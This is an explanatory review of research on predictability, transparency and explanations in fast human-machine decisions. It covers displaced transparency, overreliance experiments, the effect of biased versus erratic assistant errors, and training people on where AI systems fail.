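# Predictability instead of explanation when people and machines must act in seconds

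## Why fast decisions leave little room for explanations

Pilots, air defence crews and operators of robot teams work with automated systems that act, or call for action, within seconds. Human factors researchers, who study how people use equipment, have argued for decades about how much information such systems should give the people in charge of them, but the time available limits the amount. An adult reads plain English at about four words a second, so a 20-word explanation takes five seconds to read, not counting the time needed to judge whether it is right. An airline pilot has five seconds to begin responding to a collision avoidance command, so a pilot who read such an explanation first would start the manoeuvre late.

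Operators could learn some of what they need to know earlier, in training or a briefing. They could also receive some of it in a form that is quicker to absorb than a sentence. Researchers disagree about how much either approach can help, partly because they use terms loosely.

### Terms

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's review of research largely with military operations in mind, distinguishes two meanings of "transparency". An explanation is information about why a system acted or advised as it did, and it usually comes after the decision. Display transparency is real-time information about what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. A reason attached to a recommendation still counts as an explanation, even if the operator reads it before acting, because the system has already made its choice.

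An imaginary supply robot in a hospital stops short of a glass door. An engineer who later reads in its log that a backup sensor detected the glass and triggered the stop has an explanation. A panel on the lid reading "blocked, turning back" provides display transparency. The night nurse may need neither, because the robot has stopped at that door every night for a month and she walks round it without looking up. For her it has high predictability, meaning that she can say in advance what it will do in a given situation. She predicts this using a mental model, her internal picture of how the robot works. Her predictions at that door may be good even if the picture is crude or wrong about the sensor.

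A visitor has no such picture and has to judge from what the robot is doing now. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer a machine's goal from the start of its movement. If the robot swings left well before the junction, the visitor can tell within a step or two which ward it is heading for. The robot could also flash a light on its left side as an intent cue, a brief signal that shows what a machine is about to do.

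A robot's behaviour envelope is the range of conditions in which it behaves as expected, together with how it behaves at the edges of that range. The nurse's forecasts hold only within that range. Two robots may be equally predictable on a dry floor, but on a wet one the first halts and the second slides on through the doors. The National Academies committee uses the similar term "performance envelope", and calls a system brittle when it is at or near the limits of that envelope. The committee wanted particular attention given to cases in which the system cannot detect those limits itself, since nobody can then count on a warning.

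Three problems recur when a system's behaviour does not match what people expect. An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. Overreliance is accepting a system's advice or action when it is wrong. A nuisance activation is a warning or intervention that the operator judges unnecessary or too early, such as a robot braking for a shadow.

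### What a display has to carry

An operator who supervises a machine also has to keep track of everything else. This is usually called situation awareness, which the National Academies, following the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, define as perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means, and projecting what will come next.

In 2014 Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory and her colleagues adapted those parts into a guide to what a machine should show. Their situation awareness-based agent transparency model has three levels, where "agent" means a robot or a piece of software that acts with some independence:

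- Level 1: what the agent is doing and trying to achieve, including its plan and its progress.
- Level 2: why it is doing that, including its reasoning and the constraints it is working under.
- Level 3: what the operator should expect, including the projected outcome and the likelihood of error.

Level 2 requires reasons, so a display and an explanation can contain the same words. In *Explainable and Transparent AI*, Endsley (2019) distinguished transparency from explanation by timing and place. She described explanations as often retrospective, focused on why, and separate from the system's outputs, and transparency as live information that covers more than reasons and belongs in the interface the operator is already using.

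In the opinion of the National Academies committee, people in dynamic, time-constrained operations base immediate decisions on the real-time display, while explanations mainly improve their mental models and, through them, their situation awareness on later occasions. It thought both could affect a decision directly when people have time to review the explanation. The committee reasoned that people generally cannot absorb an extensive explanation when their workload is high, and experimenters have measured since the 1990s how much time such information adds to decisions. The committee also warned that explanations can raise trust, and with it the risk of overreliance, even when they contain no meaningful new information.

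That position rescues the display, but an operator has to read a display as well.

### Moving the information out of the moment

Christopher Miller, another human factors researcher, centred an argument on this difficulty in 2018. Operators most need transparency when it is hardest to provide. Organisations often bring in automation because the operator already has too much to do, and following the machine's status and reasons leaves the operator less attention for everything else. Sometimes the information cannot get through in time, or at all, as when a spacecraft is too far away for a timely reply or an enemy jams the radio link.

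Miller's solution is displaced transparency, which means giving people information about a system's intent and reasoning before or after the action, in planning, training or debriefing. Human organisations have long worked this way. A commander who sends out a patrol does not expect a running commentary, because they agreed beforehand on the patrol's purpose and how it would achieve it.

His worked example is a reconnaissance mission by a subordinate, human or machine. Under the plan, the subordinate spends the first hour travelling to the search area (the ingress phase) and the second hour searching it. The two-hour mark is a decision point with an agreed rule. If the subordinate has found a target, it monitors the target for another hour. If not, it crosses to an exit point. Suppose that 45 minutes have passed and no message has come.

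| Level | Operator's question | What the supervisor can work out from the plan alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is it doing? | It is on its way in, and its rough position follows from the time elapsed |
| 2 | Why? | To reach the search area and begin the search |
| 3 | What should I expect? | At one hour it will start searching |

The plan also makes later messages shorter. If the subordinate reports a target at 1:30, the supervisor knows what will happen at 2:00. If the only message is "monitoring", sent some time after 2:00, the supervisor can conclude that the search found something. A supervisor who missed the detection and asks "Why are you monitoring?" is missing only one fact. Even a failure of the plan is easier to handle. If a fuel leak rules out an hour of monitoring, both sides still know roughly where the subordinate is, how much range it needs to get home, and which objective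 they must drop.

All of this depends on the mission going to plan, or on the supervisor being told when it doesn't. Miller conceded that without communication, the supervisor can't see a deviation and has no sign that their picture of the mission is wrong. A mission timed in hours is also an easier case. It shows how a plan reduces the need for messages, but not whether a person can recall the right part of the plan in five seconds.

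Miller takes the mechanism behind the idea from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues, who treat explanation as model reconciliation, the repair of a mismatch between two mental models. People usually ask a colleague to justify a decision only when it does not fit their picture of the situation, and a good answer supplies the missing piece. A machine that prints its whole chain of reasoning delivers what Kambhampati's group calls a soliloquy, most of which the listener already knew or cannot use. If planning and debriefing have aligned the models beforehand, less explanation is needed during the action. That would also account for a finding Miller cites, that high-performing human teams often talk less than poorly integrated ones.

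According to the theory, people seek explanations when they notice a mismatch between the models, so they may not seek one when they merely assume that the models agree. An operator with a confident but false picture of the machine has no reason to ask anything until the machine does something strange. Shared planning can add to this false confidence, and Miller himself mentions groupthink as a risk.

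### Evidence for displaced transparency

Miller's strongest figure comes from a 2013 meta-analysis of debriefing by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, which pooled 46 samples with 2,136 participants. Debriefs improved effectiveness by about 25 per cent over a control group, with d = 0.67, where d is the difference between the two group averages in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average debriefed participant or team scored higher than about 75 per cent of the controls, compared with 50 per cent if debriefing had no effect. The "25 per cent" is probably this difference of 25 percentage points, not a 25 per cent increase in output.

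The effect is substantial, but it concerns people reviewing their own work, alone or with others. It does not establish whether a debrief about a machine's decisions helps people predict the machine. A person who hears in a debrief that a colleague tends to rush can draw on a lifetime of knowing people who rush, but nobody has comparable experience with targeting algorithms.

In 2018 Miller listed predictions that he had not yet been able to test, and sketched an experiment in which a person sends a robot down a corridor to fetch a medical kit from one of several side rooms. He predicted that if the person and the robot started with matching models, they would need less time, effort and communication to reach the same level of situation awareness. Sharing information before or after the task instead of during it should improve awareness even when communication is restricted. Reconciling the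 models in advance should help people infer what the robot will do in situations that nobody planned for, and debriefing should help them predict its behavior on later missions.

Four years later, Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022) noted in *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships* that researchers had shown benefits of transparency during a task but still had not evaluated its effects in the other phases. They proposed an experiment with six groups, using a system that recommends ways to stop small hostile drones. One group would get transparency in training, briefing, mission and debrief, one would get it in none of them, and each of the other four would go without it in a different phase. The group that lacks transparency only during the mission matches Miller's case exactly.

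Barber and colleagues also saw that a fair comparison is hard to make, because much of what counts as transparency during a mission is information the operator needs to do the job. Removing it reduces transparency but also makes the task harder to perform. The experiment's results do not appear to have been published, and no other direct test of displaced transparency has surfaced.

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about Miller's premise that the drawbacks of live transparency can outweigh its benefits. In the study, 24 rated US Army aviators did four jobs at once on a desktop simulator: answer warning lights within five seconds, respond to radio calls, keep a drifting circle on target, and balance fuel between tanks. An automated assistant took over some of the jobs when the modelled workload rose too high. The display showed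 the assistant's state and rationale in only half the sessions. The experimenters also varied whether the assistant needed the pilot's approval before taking over.

Vogl and colleagues expected the transparent display to lower workload and improve awareness. Instead, it raised workload (η² = 0.35, where η² is roughly the share of variation in the scores associated with the display), and the pilots understood the situation and predicted how it would develop better with the opaque display (η² = 0.29). They concluded that designers should reserve transparency for training, rehearsal or when the operator requests it. Miller recommends something similar, but the study did not test whether the information would work in a briefing.

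The extra workload, however, appeared mainly when pilots had both a transparent display and a takeover to approve, so the burden may come from having to both read and decide. Asking pilots for approval also improved comprehension more than either display style did (η² = 0.58). This may be because a pilot who has just approved a takeover knows it is coming, and so gets the useful part of an explanation without reading a rationale. The study tested 24 people on a low-fidelity simulator with one particular panel, which is too little to show how a good cockpit display would perform.

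*Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency* (Bond, Glenister and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result about workload. Its 45 participants fished with drones in a game that simulated the work of a Navy patrol aircraft crew, and they received different amounts of detail. When a drone could not drop its line, the least detailed version reported only an error, the middle version added that the error concerned deployment, and the most detailed gave the cause, such as having run out of a certain bait. Participants became overwhelmed as the detail increased, and neither their catch nor their situation awareness improved.

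Other evidence favors transparency. The National Academies committee cites a review of 15 studies that found significant support for using transparency to help people who have lost track of what the automation they monitor is doing. It also lists several experiments in which perceived workload did not rise with transparency. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent. Letting operators choose the level of transparency gave no further gain over a fixed level, so transparency on request may not solve the workload problem. The types of information vary so much between studies that "more transparency" hardly means the same thing from one to the next. Miller's premise holds for some displays under heavy multitasking, but the evidence does not support it as a general law.

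### Systems that keep changing

Displaced transparency also assumes that what an operator learned in training stays true. Endsley challenged this assumption in her 2019 talk. A system that learns may have no rules to teach in a classroom, and its developers may update it monthly, weekly or even daily. The operator's mental model then becomes outdated, and the operator can't tell which parts are wrong. Endsley concluded that you "can't just train once and be done." On this view, the live display matters more when a system learns, because only the display can keep up with the changes. She wanted the display to also show the system's performance limits, so that the operator can judge whether the system can handle what is coming or needs help.

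The National Academies committee shared Endsley's worry about stale models and expected a growing need for both live transparency and explanations to make up for them. It left the timing of transparency, on which Endsley and Miller disagree, as an open research question and asked for answers specific to the type of operation and the time available.

The two arguments partly address different problems. Endsley is right that a briefing about last month's software can mislead, but operators with an outdated mental model still have only five seconds to act. Miller is right about the five seconds but has no answer for a machine that changed overnight. The choice between the arguments depends largely on how the system changes. Endsley's applies to a system that learns continuously in service. If developers instead train, freeze and release the system in versions, it behaves like any other fixed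 machine between releases, and operators can train again for each version, provided that somebody tells them what has changed. When a system acts in seconds and changes without notice, neither training nor displayed explanations can help operators enough. The remedy is then probably to restrict how far the system's behaviour may change between one training course and the next.

Recent design guidance is closer to Endsley's view. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) distilled fourteen rules of thumb from 120 articles and revised them after feedback from 21 practitioners in two groups. One rule is that displays should let users predict, to a reasonable degree, what the system will do and how its behaviour is changing over time. The researchers argue that people cannot coordinate with a machine they cannot predict, and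 that in fast work they may have no time to recover from a surprise. A related rule is that the system should always show its mode, meaning its current set of behaviours and goals, and the conditions that will switch it to another.

Another rule is that the display should let people see when the automation has misinterpreted the situation, even if the automation has not detected the error. The display therefore has to show the machine's interpretation next to the raw data so that the operator can compare them. That comparison may take too long for the fastest decisions. Jalaeian and colleagues say that the rules still need testing in practice.

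When there is no time for an explanation, designers and trainers can try three substitutes. The machine can behave as its operator already expects, so that there is nothing to explain. It can show what it is about to do through the way it moves or through a cue that can be read at a glance. Or the operator can learn beforehand where the machine works and where it fails. Laboratories, airlines and armed forces have tried all three, and some of these attempts have led to deaths.

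## Experiments on AI explanations under time pressure

Designers would not need these substitutes if people could absorb an explanation quickly and use it to catch the machine's mistakes. Researchers have tested this mostly on members of the public making on-screen decisions with help from an AI system. None of the tasks required a response as fast as a cockpit alarm does, and wrong answers harmed nobody. But in a laboratory, researchers can measure what accident investigators can't, such as how many seconds a written explanation adds to a decision.

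### How long people spend on an explanation

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked online participants to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each person judged 15 student records, with details such as grades, family background and debts. They gave their own answer, saw the AI system's prediction, and then gave a final answer. The system was right about 11 of the 15 students.

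The analysis covers 283 people in four groups. One group saw only the prediction. The other three also saw which facts about the student had pushed the prediction up or down, shown as red and green highlighting in the record, as a bar chart, or as written text. All three formats contained the same information, but the second decision took 1.9 times as long with highlighting as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart, and 4.0 times as long with the text.

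Even so, few participants can have read the text in full. The sample that Spillner and colleagues print is about 270 words long, which would take more than a minute to read at four words a second. Across the four groups, half of all final decisions took less than 5.9 seconds. In 44.8 per cent of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation, and that includes the time up to their final answer, so they may have spent even less time reading. The researchers describe no time limit, and some participants took several minutes over a case. Those who hurried did so by choice, perhaps because people paid to complete an online study gain by finishing early.

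The researchers also hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling readers to choose the answer that contradicted both the student's record and the AI system's advice. Only the bar chart and text groups could have found it, and 87 per cent of those tested missed it. Spillner and colleagues first suspected that hardly anyone had taken the task seriously. They later decided that the instruction had been "too well hidden", because participants were solving the cases about as well as people in an earlier laboratory session. The instruction was also in the easiest case, where every participant had already picked the correct answer and the system agreed with them. The result therefore shows how rarely people study the reasons for advice they already accept.

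Participants paid more attention when the advice surprised them. They took about twice as long over the second decision when the system disagreed with their first answer as when it agreed. The theory of model reconciliation would predict this.

Final answers given in under two seconds were right 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.8 per cent for those that took more than 20 seconds. People probably spent longer on the harder cases, so the comparison doesn't prove that reading does harm, but it shows no sign of a benefit either.

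The explanations changed people's minds, but often in the wrong direction. Among participants with no previous experience of AI, those who received the text explanation switched to the system's advice in 76.7 per cent of cases where they were wrong and it was right, and in 73.3 per cent of cases where they were right and it was wrong. The text misled participants with AI experience less often (36.9 per cent), but they accepted correct advice only about half the time. These subgroups are small and the researchers compared them only descriptively, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

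### Advice with a timer running

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), participants played doctors prescribing medicine to sick aliens, with a clock on the screen. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. One rule, for example, called for tranquillisers if the alien had migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure. Low blood pressure was not on the alien's list of symptoms, so the participant had to deduce it from another rule. The AI system recommended a medicine and gave a one-line reason that named the deduced symptom. Its recommendation was the best one 60 per cent of the time, valid but second-best 20 per cent, and wrong 20 per cent.

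Some participants saw this advice together with the puzzle. Others had to give their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the advice. Earlier studies had found that answering first makes people less likely to accept bad advice. A control group got no advice, and another group got a random mix of all three arrangements. The time pressure came from two countdowns, one for the whole session and one of 60 seconds for each puzzle. The puzzle countdown turned red when it ran out, but participants could still answer.

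Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that participants followed. In their first experiment, 159 people completed four five-minute blocks, alternating between blocks with and without the timers. Overreliance on advice shown first was 51 per cent without the timers and 56 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The design may have hidden a larger effect, because people who had worked with the timers kept the same pace without them.

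In the second experiment, each of the 316 people therefore worked either with timers throughout or without them. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for people without timers and the second is for people with them. The accuracy score gives half a point for a second-best medicine.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
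| Advice shown first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first, then advice | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

When the advice came first, time pressure raised overreliance by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large in fewer than one in a hundred experiments). The standard errors imply a plausible range of roughly 7 to 29 points. Swaroop and colleagues had predicted a rise, based on research on anchoring. People tend to start from the first answer they see and reason from there, and a deadline cuts that reasoning short.

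The advice still helped under time pressure. People who saw it before answering scored 0.74, compared with 0.51 for people without it, and took slightly less time. People who answered on their own before seeing the advice accepted bad advice less often, but needed 14 seconds more per puzzle. That is nearly three times as long as an airline pilot has to begin responding to a collision avoidance command, so this safeguard is too slow for the fastest work.

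The reasons in this experiment were short and easy to check, which should have made it a favourable test. But because a second-best medicine was still a valid treatment, a participant who checked the reason for it would find that it held, without learning that another medicine matched more of the symptoms. Some of the overreliance may have come from participants who checked the reason correctly and stopped there.

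Every recommendation came with an explanation, so the experiment cannot show what the explanation contributed. The recommendation alone might have produced the whole 18-point rise, or the explanation might have made the rise smaller. Swaroop and colleagues suggest adding a recommendation-only group in later work. They also cite a study by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the advice less. Time pressure can apparently make people stick with whichever answer came first, their own or the machine's.

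*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) separated the explanation from the recommendation, but without time pressure. The team, led from the US Army Research Laboratory, asked 320 people to judge whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by a large language model, an AI system that generates text. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the rest also read the model's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

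The explanations made no measurable difference to accuracy. Participants followed the predictions more often with a neutral explanation than without one. An exploratory analysis suggested that this didn't help because reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones. The model dated from 2024, but the team also generated explanations with newer models and found them similar enough to expect the same pattern.

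Marusich and colleagues displayed the text word by word so that people would read it, and started timing only when it was complete. Their response times therefore exclude reading time, which would be the main delay in fast work. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down even after the full text had appeared.

Neither experiment shows how time pressure and explanations interact, because Swaroop's team gave an explanation at every level of time pressure and Marusich's team varied the explanations without setting a time limit. If the effects add up, an explanation would make overreliance under time pressure even worse. But people in a hurry might just as well skip the explanation, as many of Spillner's participants seem to have done, and so not be influenced by it. Settling this would take a single experiment that varies both time pressure and explanations.

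### Explanations from a partner in a running game

Alien patients wait until the doctor has decided, but a robot teammate keeps working while its human partner reads, so the explanation takes the person's attention away from the job. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, measured this effect in the building game Minecraft. A person and a software partner had to put up a four-level, 89-piece house as fast as they could. The partner fetched materials and made some of the tools and parts, but only the person could build.

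In all three conditions, the person could see the game from the partner's point of view. One condition showed nothing else. Another also showed a short phrase naming the partner's current action, such as "Craft Axe". The third showed a decision tree, a branching diagram of the rules the partner used to choose its actions, with the branch in use highlighted.

Paleja and colleagues first tested whether these displays informed people who had nothing else to do. They showed 48 people about ten minutes of recorded play in each condition, pausing every two minutes to question them. Both the phrase and the tree improved people's understanding of the partner's decisions, but only the tree measurably improved their ability to predict the partner's next action.

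Then 30 other people, all with at least 20 hours' experience of the game, built the house with the partner. The researchers split them into 13 "novices" and 17 "experts" according to how fast they had built the same house alone. Novices finished faster with the status phrase than with no explanation or with the decision tree, which gave them no benefit. Experts took longer with explanations than without, and longer still when the screen also showed the partner's guesses about what the experts were doing.

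The display that was best for prediction while people watched did not speed up anyone who had to play. The one that helped novices told them in two or three words what the partner was doing but not why, so it provided the first level of transparency without the second. That fits a preference for brief cues over explanations, although Army researchers have found gains from displaying a robot's reasoning in other tasks.

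Paleja and colleagues suspect that the experts lost time because they didn't need the information. The partner was designed to be cooperative, and experienced players may already have found most of its actions predictable. If so, the explanation only took up their attention. The experiment did not measure what they expected, so this is a guess. The researchers also divided participants into novices and experts only after noticing two clusters of building times, and both groups are small. Vogl and colleagues found that US Army aviators also did worse with a display of the automation's rationale, which makes the result for experts easier to believe.

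Novices and experts both rated the partner with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the partner without explanations, although the two partners were the same program. The decision tree made nobody faster, but a designer who asked the players which display to install would have chosen it.

### Shorter explanations

Supporters of explanation can fairly object that nobody would show 270 words or a decision tree to a pilot who has five seconds to act. They would shorten the explanation to suit the time available and leave the rest for later.

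*Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that does this automatically for emergency teams ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). Sensors would track the operator's brain activity, heartbeat and eye movements, and software would use them to estimate workload, stress and mood. The software would combine these estimates with a score for the AI system's performance to estimate whether the operator's trust is low, medium or high. Under heavy load or time pressure, explanations would last two to three seconds, enough for 8 to 12 words at normal reading speed. The operator of a search and rescue drone might hear "Clear path detected. High certainty." When things calmed down, the system would offer more detail.

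Fernando and colleagues have not tested the framework with users, and parts of it fit existing evidence poorly. They cite Paleja's experiment in support of matching an explanation's length to the operator's workload, but the experiment did not vary how long explanations lasted. They also recommend step-by-step detail for experienced users, but the experts in Paleja's experiment got slower as they received more information.

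A greater problem is that the framework aims to increase trust. When the AI system performs badly, one option is to give the operator a reassuring explanation. But the operator's heart may be racing because they have noticed the machine making a mistake, and reassurance would then encourage them to rely on it too much. Fernando and colleagues call for safeguards against misplaced trust but leave them to future work.

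The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is basing its AI rules on the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) summarises this guidance. Users should receive clear, relevant and reliable information about how a system reaches its conclusions, which EASA calls operational explainability. The guidance also treats the level of detail and the time needed to obtain an explanation as part of the design problem, which implies that a correct explanation can fail because it arrives too late or takes too long to read.

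So far this is guidance, not a binding rule for cockpits. EASA opened its first regulatory proposal on AI for comment in November 2025, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). Comments closed in March, and the agency had not responded to them by September, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular parts of aviation.

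Ryan also describes a cockpit assistant, shown at an EASA conference, that helps crews organise information and compare options. Its maker says the crew will be able to trace its reasoning, but this is a design aim rather than a test result. Comparing options is also better suited to diverting to another airport than to avoiding an imminent collision.

In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment. It extends the guidance to advanced automation whose human user may be far away or absent. An absent user cannot read a live explanation, so such systems would depend heavily on displaced transparency.

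Venditti and colleagues applied the existing guidance to an assistant for air traffic controllers at Alicante airport in Spain. The assistant suggests the order in which aircraft should use the single runway. They borrowed from construal level theory, the idea in psychology that people think about distant things in general terms and near things in detail. McDermott and Folds had earlier used the theory to sort military information into six layers, which took from ten seconds to more than an hour to absorb. Venditti and colleagues reduced the six layers to four.

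| Layer | What the controller gets | When | Time to take it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of expected arrivals and departures | Before and during work | Under 5 seconds |
| 2 | The new order, with a brief reason | During work | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | The data and steps behind the change | During work, on request | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | A log of all changes in the session | Afterwards | 1 to 5 minutes |

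Controllers have tried early, simple prototypes of this design, and the team removed layers that the controllers found unnecessary. The team planned a final test with a realistic prototype for the end of 2025. The times in the table are design targets, not measurements of how fast controllers read. They suit a job in which the order of aircraft takes minutes to develop. Only the first layer would fit into the five seconds a pilot has, and it contains no reasons.

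The second layer, which the team expects controllers to use most, contains hardly any explanation either. The researchers considered several ways to word the reason for an aircraft's place in the order and chose the simplest: "Expected time to use the runway", followed by the time. If the order changes, the layer also briefly shows which aircraft has moved ahead of which. A controller who reads this learns what will happen and when, but almost nothing about how the software worked it out.

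## Training people on where a system fails

An operator who already knows how a machine tends to fail has less to work out when it does. People get used to a robot arm's movements by watching it, and fighter pilots practise with drone wingmen in simulators. Boeing 737 MAX pilots, by contrast, received no training on a flight control function that contributed to two crashes. Such training works only if the machine's failures follow a pattern that people can learn and that still holds when they need it.

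### Steady errors and erratic errors

In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021) had 30 people defend cities against falling missiles in a video game. A software assistant aimed the gun by moving a crosshair, but only the player could fire, and they could take over the aiming at any moment. Players had three 90-second rounds with each assistant, and the missiles appeared more often each round, up to one per second.

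The researchers tuned two assistants to hit about 70 per cent of the missiles when playing alone, and two others to hit about 30 per cent. One assistant at each level was biased, so its aim was consistently off in one direction, for example too high and too far right, with some random scatter. The other was erratic, with errors in any direction. Players learned these error patterns only by playing. They also played without an assistant, and with a perfect one that helped them destroy 98 per cent of the missiles.

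| | No assistant | Accurate, biased | Accurate, erratic | Inaccurate, biased | Inaccurate, erratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles destroyed | 64% | 82% | 72% | 60% | 58% |
| Seconds per round the player spent aiming | 25.1 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 24.2 | 27.7 |
| Workload score | – | 9.6 | 11.6 | 14.6 | 15.5 |
| Trust, from 1 to 11 | – | 7.8 | 6.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

At the 70 per cent level, the biased assistant did better on every measure. Players destroyed more missiles with it (p < 0.0001, d = 0.86) and relied on it more, spending half as long aiming on their own (p < 0.0001, d = 0.81). They also reported less workload (p = 0.006, d = 0.62) and more trust (p = 0.001, d = 0.86).

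At the 30 per cent level, the type of error hardly mattered. Workload was slightly lower with the biased assistant (p = 0.047, d = 0.26), but players trusted both assistants equally little and destroyed fewer missiles with either one than on their own. Daronnat and colleagues concluded that the accuracy was too low for players to tell the errors apart. The inaccurate assistants also had more random scatter, which players could not correct.

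The researchers matched the assistants using tests that found no significant difference between their solo scores, which does not prove that the scores were equal. They also never asked players to predict where the assistant would aim next. Players may have learned to predict the error, or may have nudged the crosshair back without noticing any pattern, as a driver does in a car that pulls to the left.

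### The part of an error that an operator can subtract

Some simple arithmetic shows why a steady error is easier to work with. Suppose that the biased assistant aims 4 millimetres too far to the right on average, and that its shots scatter around that point with a standard deviation of 3 millimetres. The erratic assistant is on target on average, with a scatter of 5 millimetres. Each error is the bias plus a random part. Squaring the errors stops left and right from cancelling out, and because the random part averages zero, the mean comes to

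mean squared error = bias² + variance

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. The biased assistant scores 4² + 3² = 25 and the erratic one 0² + 5² = 25, so an accuracy test would rate them the same. But a player who has learned the bias can aim 4 millimetres further left. That removes the first term and leaves 9, so the typical miss shrinks from 5 millimetres to 3. With the erratic assistant, the player has nothing constant to subtract.

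Scatter also slows learning. If the player estimates the bias by averaging the errors of k earlier shots, the mean squared error after correction is the variance multiplied by (1 + 1/k). For the biased assistant, that is 18 after one shot and 10 after nine. With the erratic assistant, a player who corrects for a single chance miss adds the scatter of that shot to the scatter of the next, which doubles the mean squared error from 25 to 50.

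### Failures that follow a short rule

Much of the advice that AI systems give is either right or wrong, unlike an aiming error, which can be large or small. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong the error boundary. An operator who knows where this line runs can accept the advice on one side and override it on the other, without studying why the system succeeds or fails.

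Bansal and colleagues expected people to learn where a system fails more easily if a short rule describes the failures and has no exceptions. In their example, a system advises doctors on which patients are likely to return to hospital. The system might always fail for young patients with low blood pressure, which is easy to remember. If it also failed for old patients with high blood pressure, the doctor would have two combinations to remember. And if it was right about one in ten of those young patients, the doctor could never be quite sure of the rule.

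They tested this with a game set on a production line. An AI system called Marvin labelled each object as defective or not, and the player either accepted the label or pressed a button that supplied the right answer. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing. If p is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays only when 4p − 16(1 − p) is above zero, so p must exceed 80 per cent. The researchers had generated the correct labels from a random rule, so players could not judge the objects themselves and could earn well only by learning when Marvin failed.

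One player's record shows how slowly people can learn even a two-word rule. Marvin failed on small circles. The player learned to distrust small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, eventually learned to distrust those too, and then accepted a wrong label for a small red one. The player worked out only after that mistake that colour made no difference. Most of the mistakes came in the first 45 rounds.

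On average, players came closer to the best possible score with practice. They earned more when the rule for Marvin's failures used one combination of two features than when it used two such combinations, and they generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. Exceptions to the rule also made learning harder. The share of players who made the best choice still rose over time when Marvin failed on only 85 or 70 per cent of the objects covered by the rule and never on the others. The share stayed close to 50 per cent when Marvin failed on 85 per cent of the objects covered by the rule and 15 per cent of the rest.

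The payoffs may explain part of that result, though it looks like a limit on what people can learn. When Marvin was right 85 per cent of the time outside the rule, accepting its label earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it was always right there, so players had little to gain from finding the rule. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying. This probably removed some who had tried and failed, which would make learning look easier than it was.

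Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers consider where each model fails when choosing between models. A slightly less accurate model may lead to better decisions overall if people can tell when to override it.

### Updates that break what people have learned

Knowing where a system fails can make people do worse after developers improve it. Suppose a player has worked out that Marvin fails on small circles, which make up 20 of every 100 objects. The player overrides Marvin on those and accepts the other 80 labels, all of them correct, earning 4 cents for each and 320 cents in total. The developers then release a version that handles small circles perfectly but fails on 10 of the other objects, which raises Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent. The player still overrides it on every small circle and accepts everything else. The player now earns 4 cents for each of 70 correct labels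 but loses 16 cents for each of 10 wrong ones, for a total of 120 cents.

Fixing an aiming assistant can have the same effect. If engineers remove the 4-millimetre bias, the assistant's own mean squared error drops from 25 to 9. A player who keeps aiming 4 millimetres to the left to offset the old bias brings the error back up to 25.

In a separate 2019 study, Bansal's group showed that an update can make an AI system more accurate and still lower the team's performance. They measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. For the new Marvin, that is 70 out of 80, or 87.5 per cent. They suggest training new versions with a penalty for errors on cases where users have learned to trust the system.

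Updates that introduce few new errors partly address Endsley's concern that updates leave operators with outdated mental models, because people have less to relearn. But the compatibility score counts every case equally, so an update could score 99 per cent and still fail in the one situation where the operator has five seconds to act.

### Lessons built from examples

Forty-five rounds of trial and error are tolerable in a game played for cents, but when mistakes are more serious, someone has to teach people where the system fails before they start work. Researchers call this onboarding.

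*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) uses an algorithm to choose the examples for such a course. The paper assumes that people judge a new case by recalling similar ones, and fall back on habit if they remember none, so each example teaches something about a whole region of similar cases. At each step, the algorithm adds the example that should most reduce the joint errors of the person and the AI system. The designer can also require that most cases in a region call for the same decision, so that the lesson has few exceptions.

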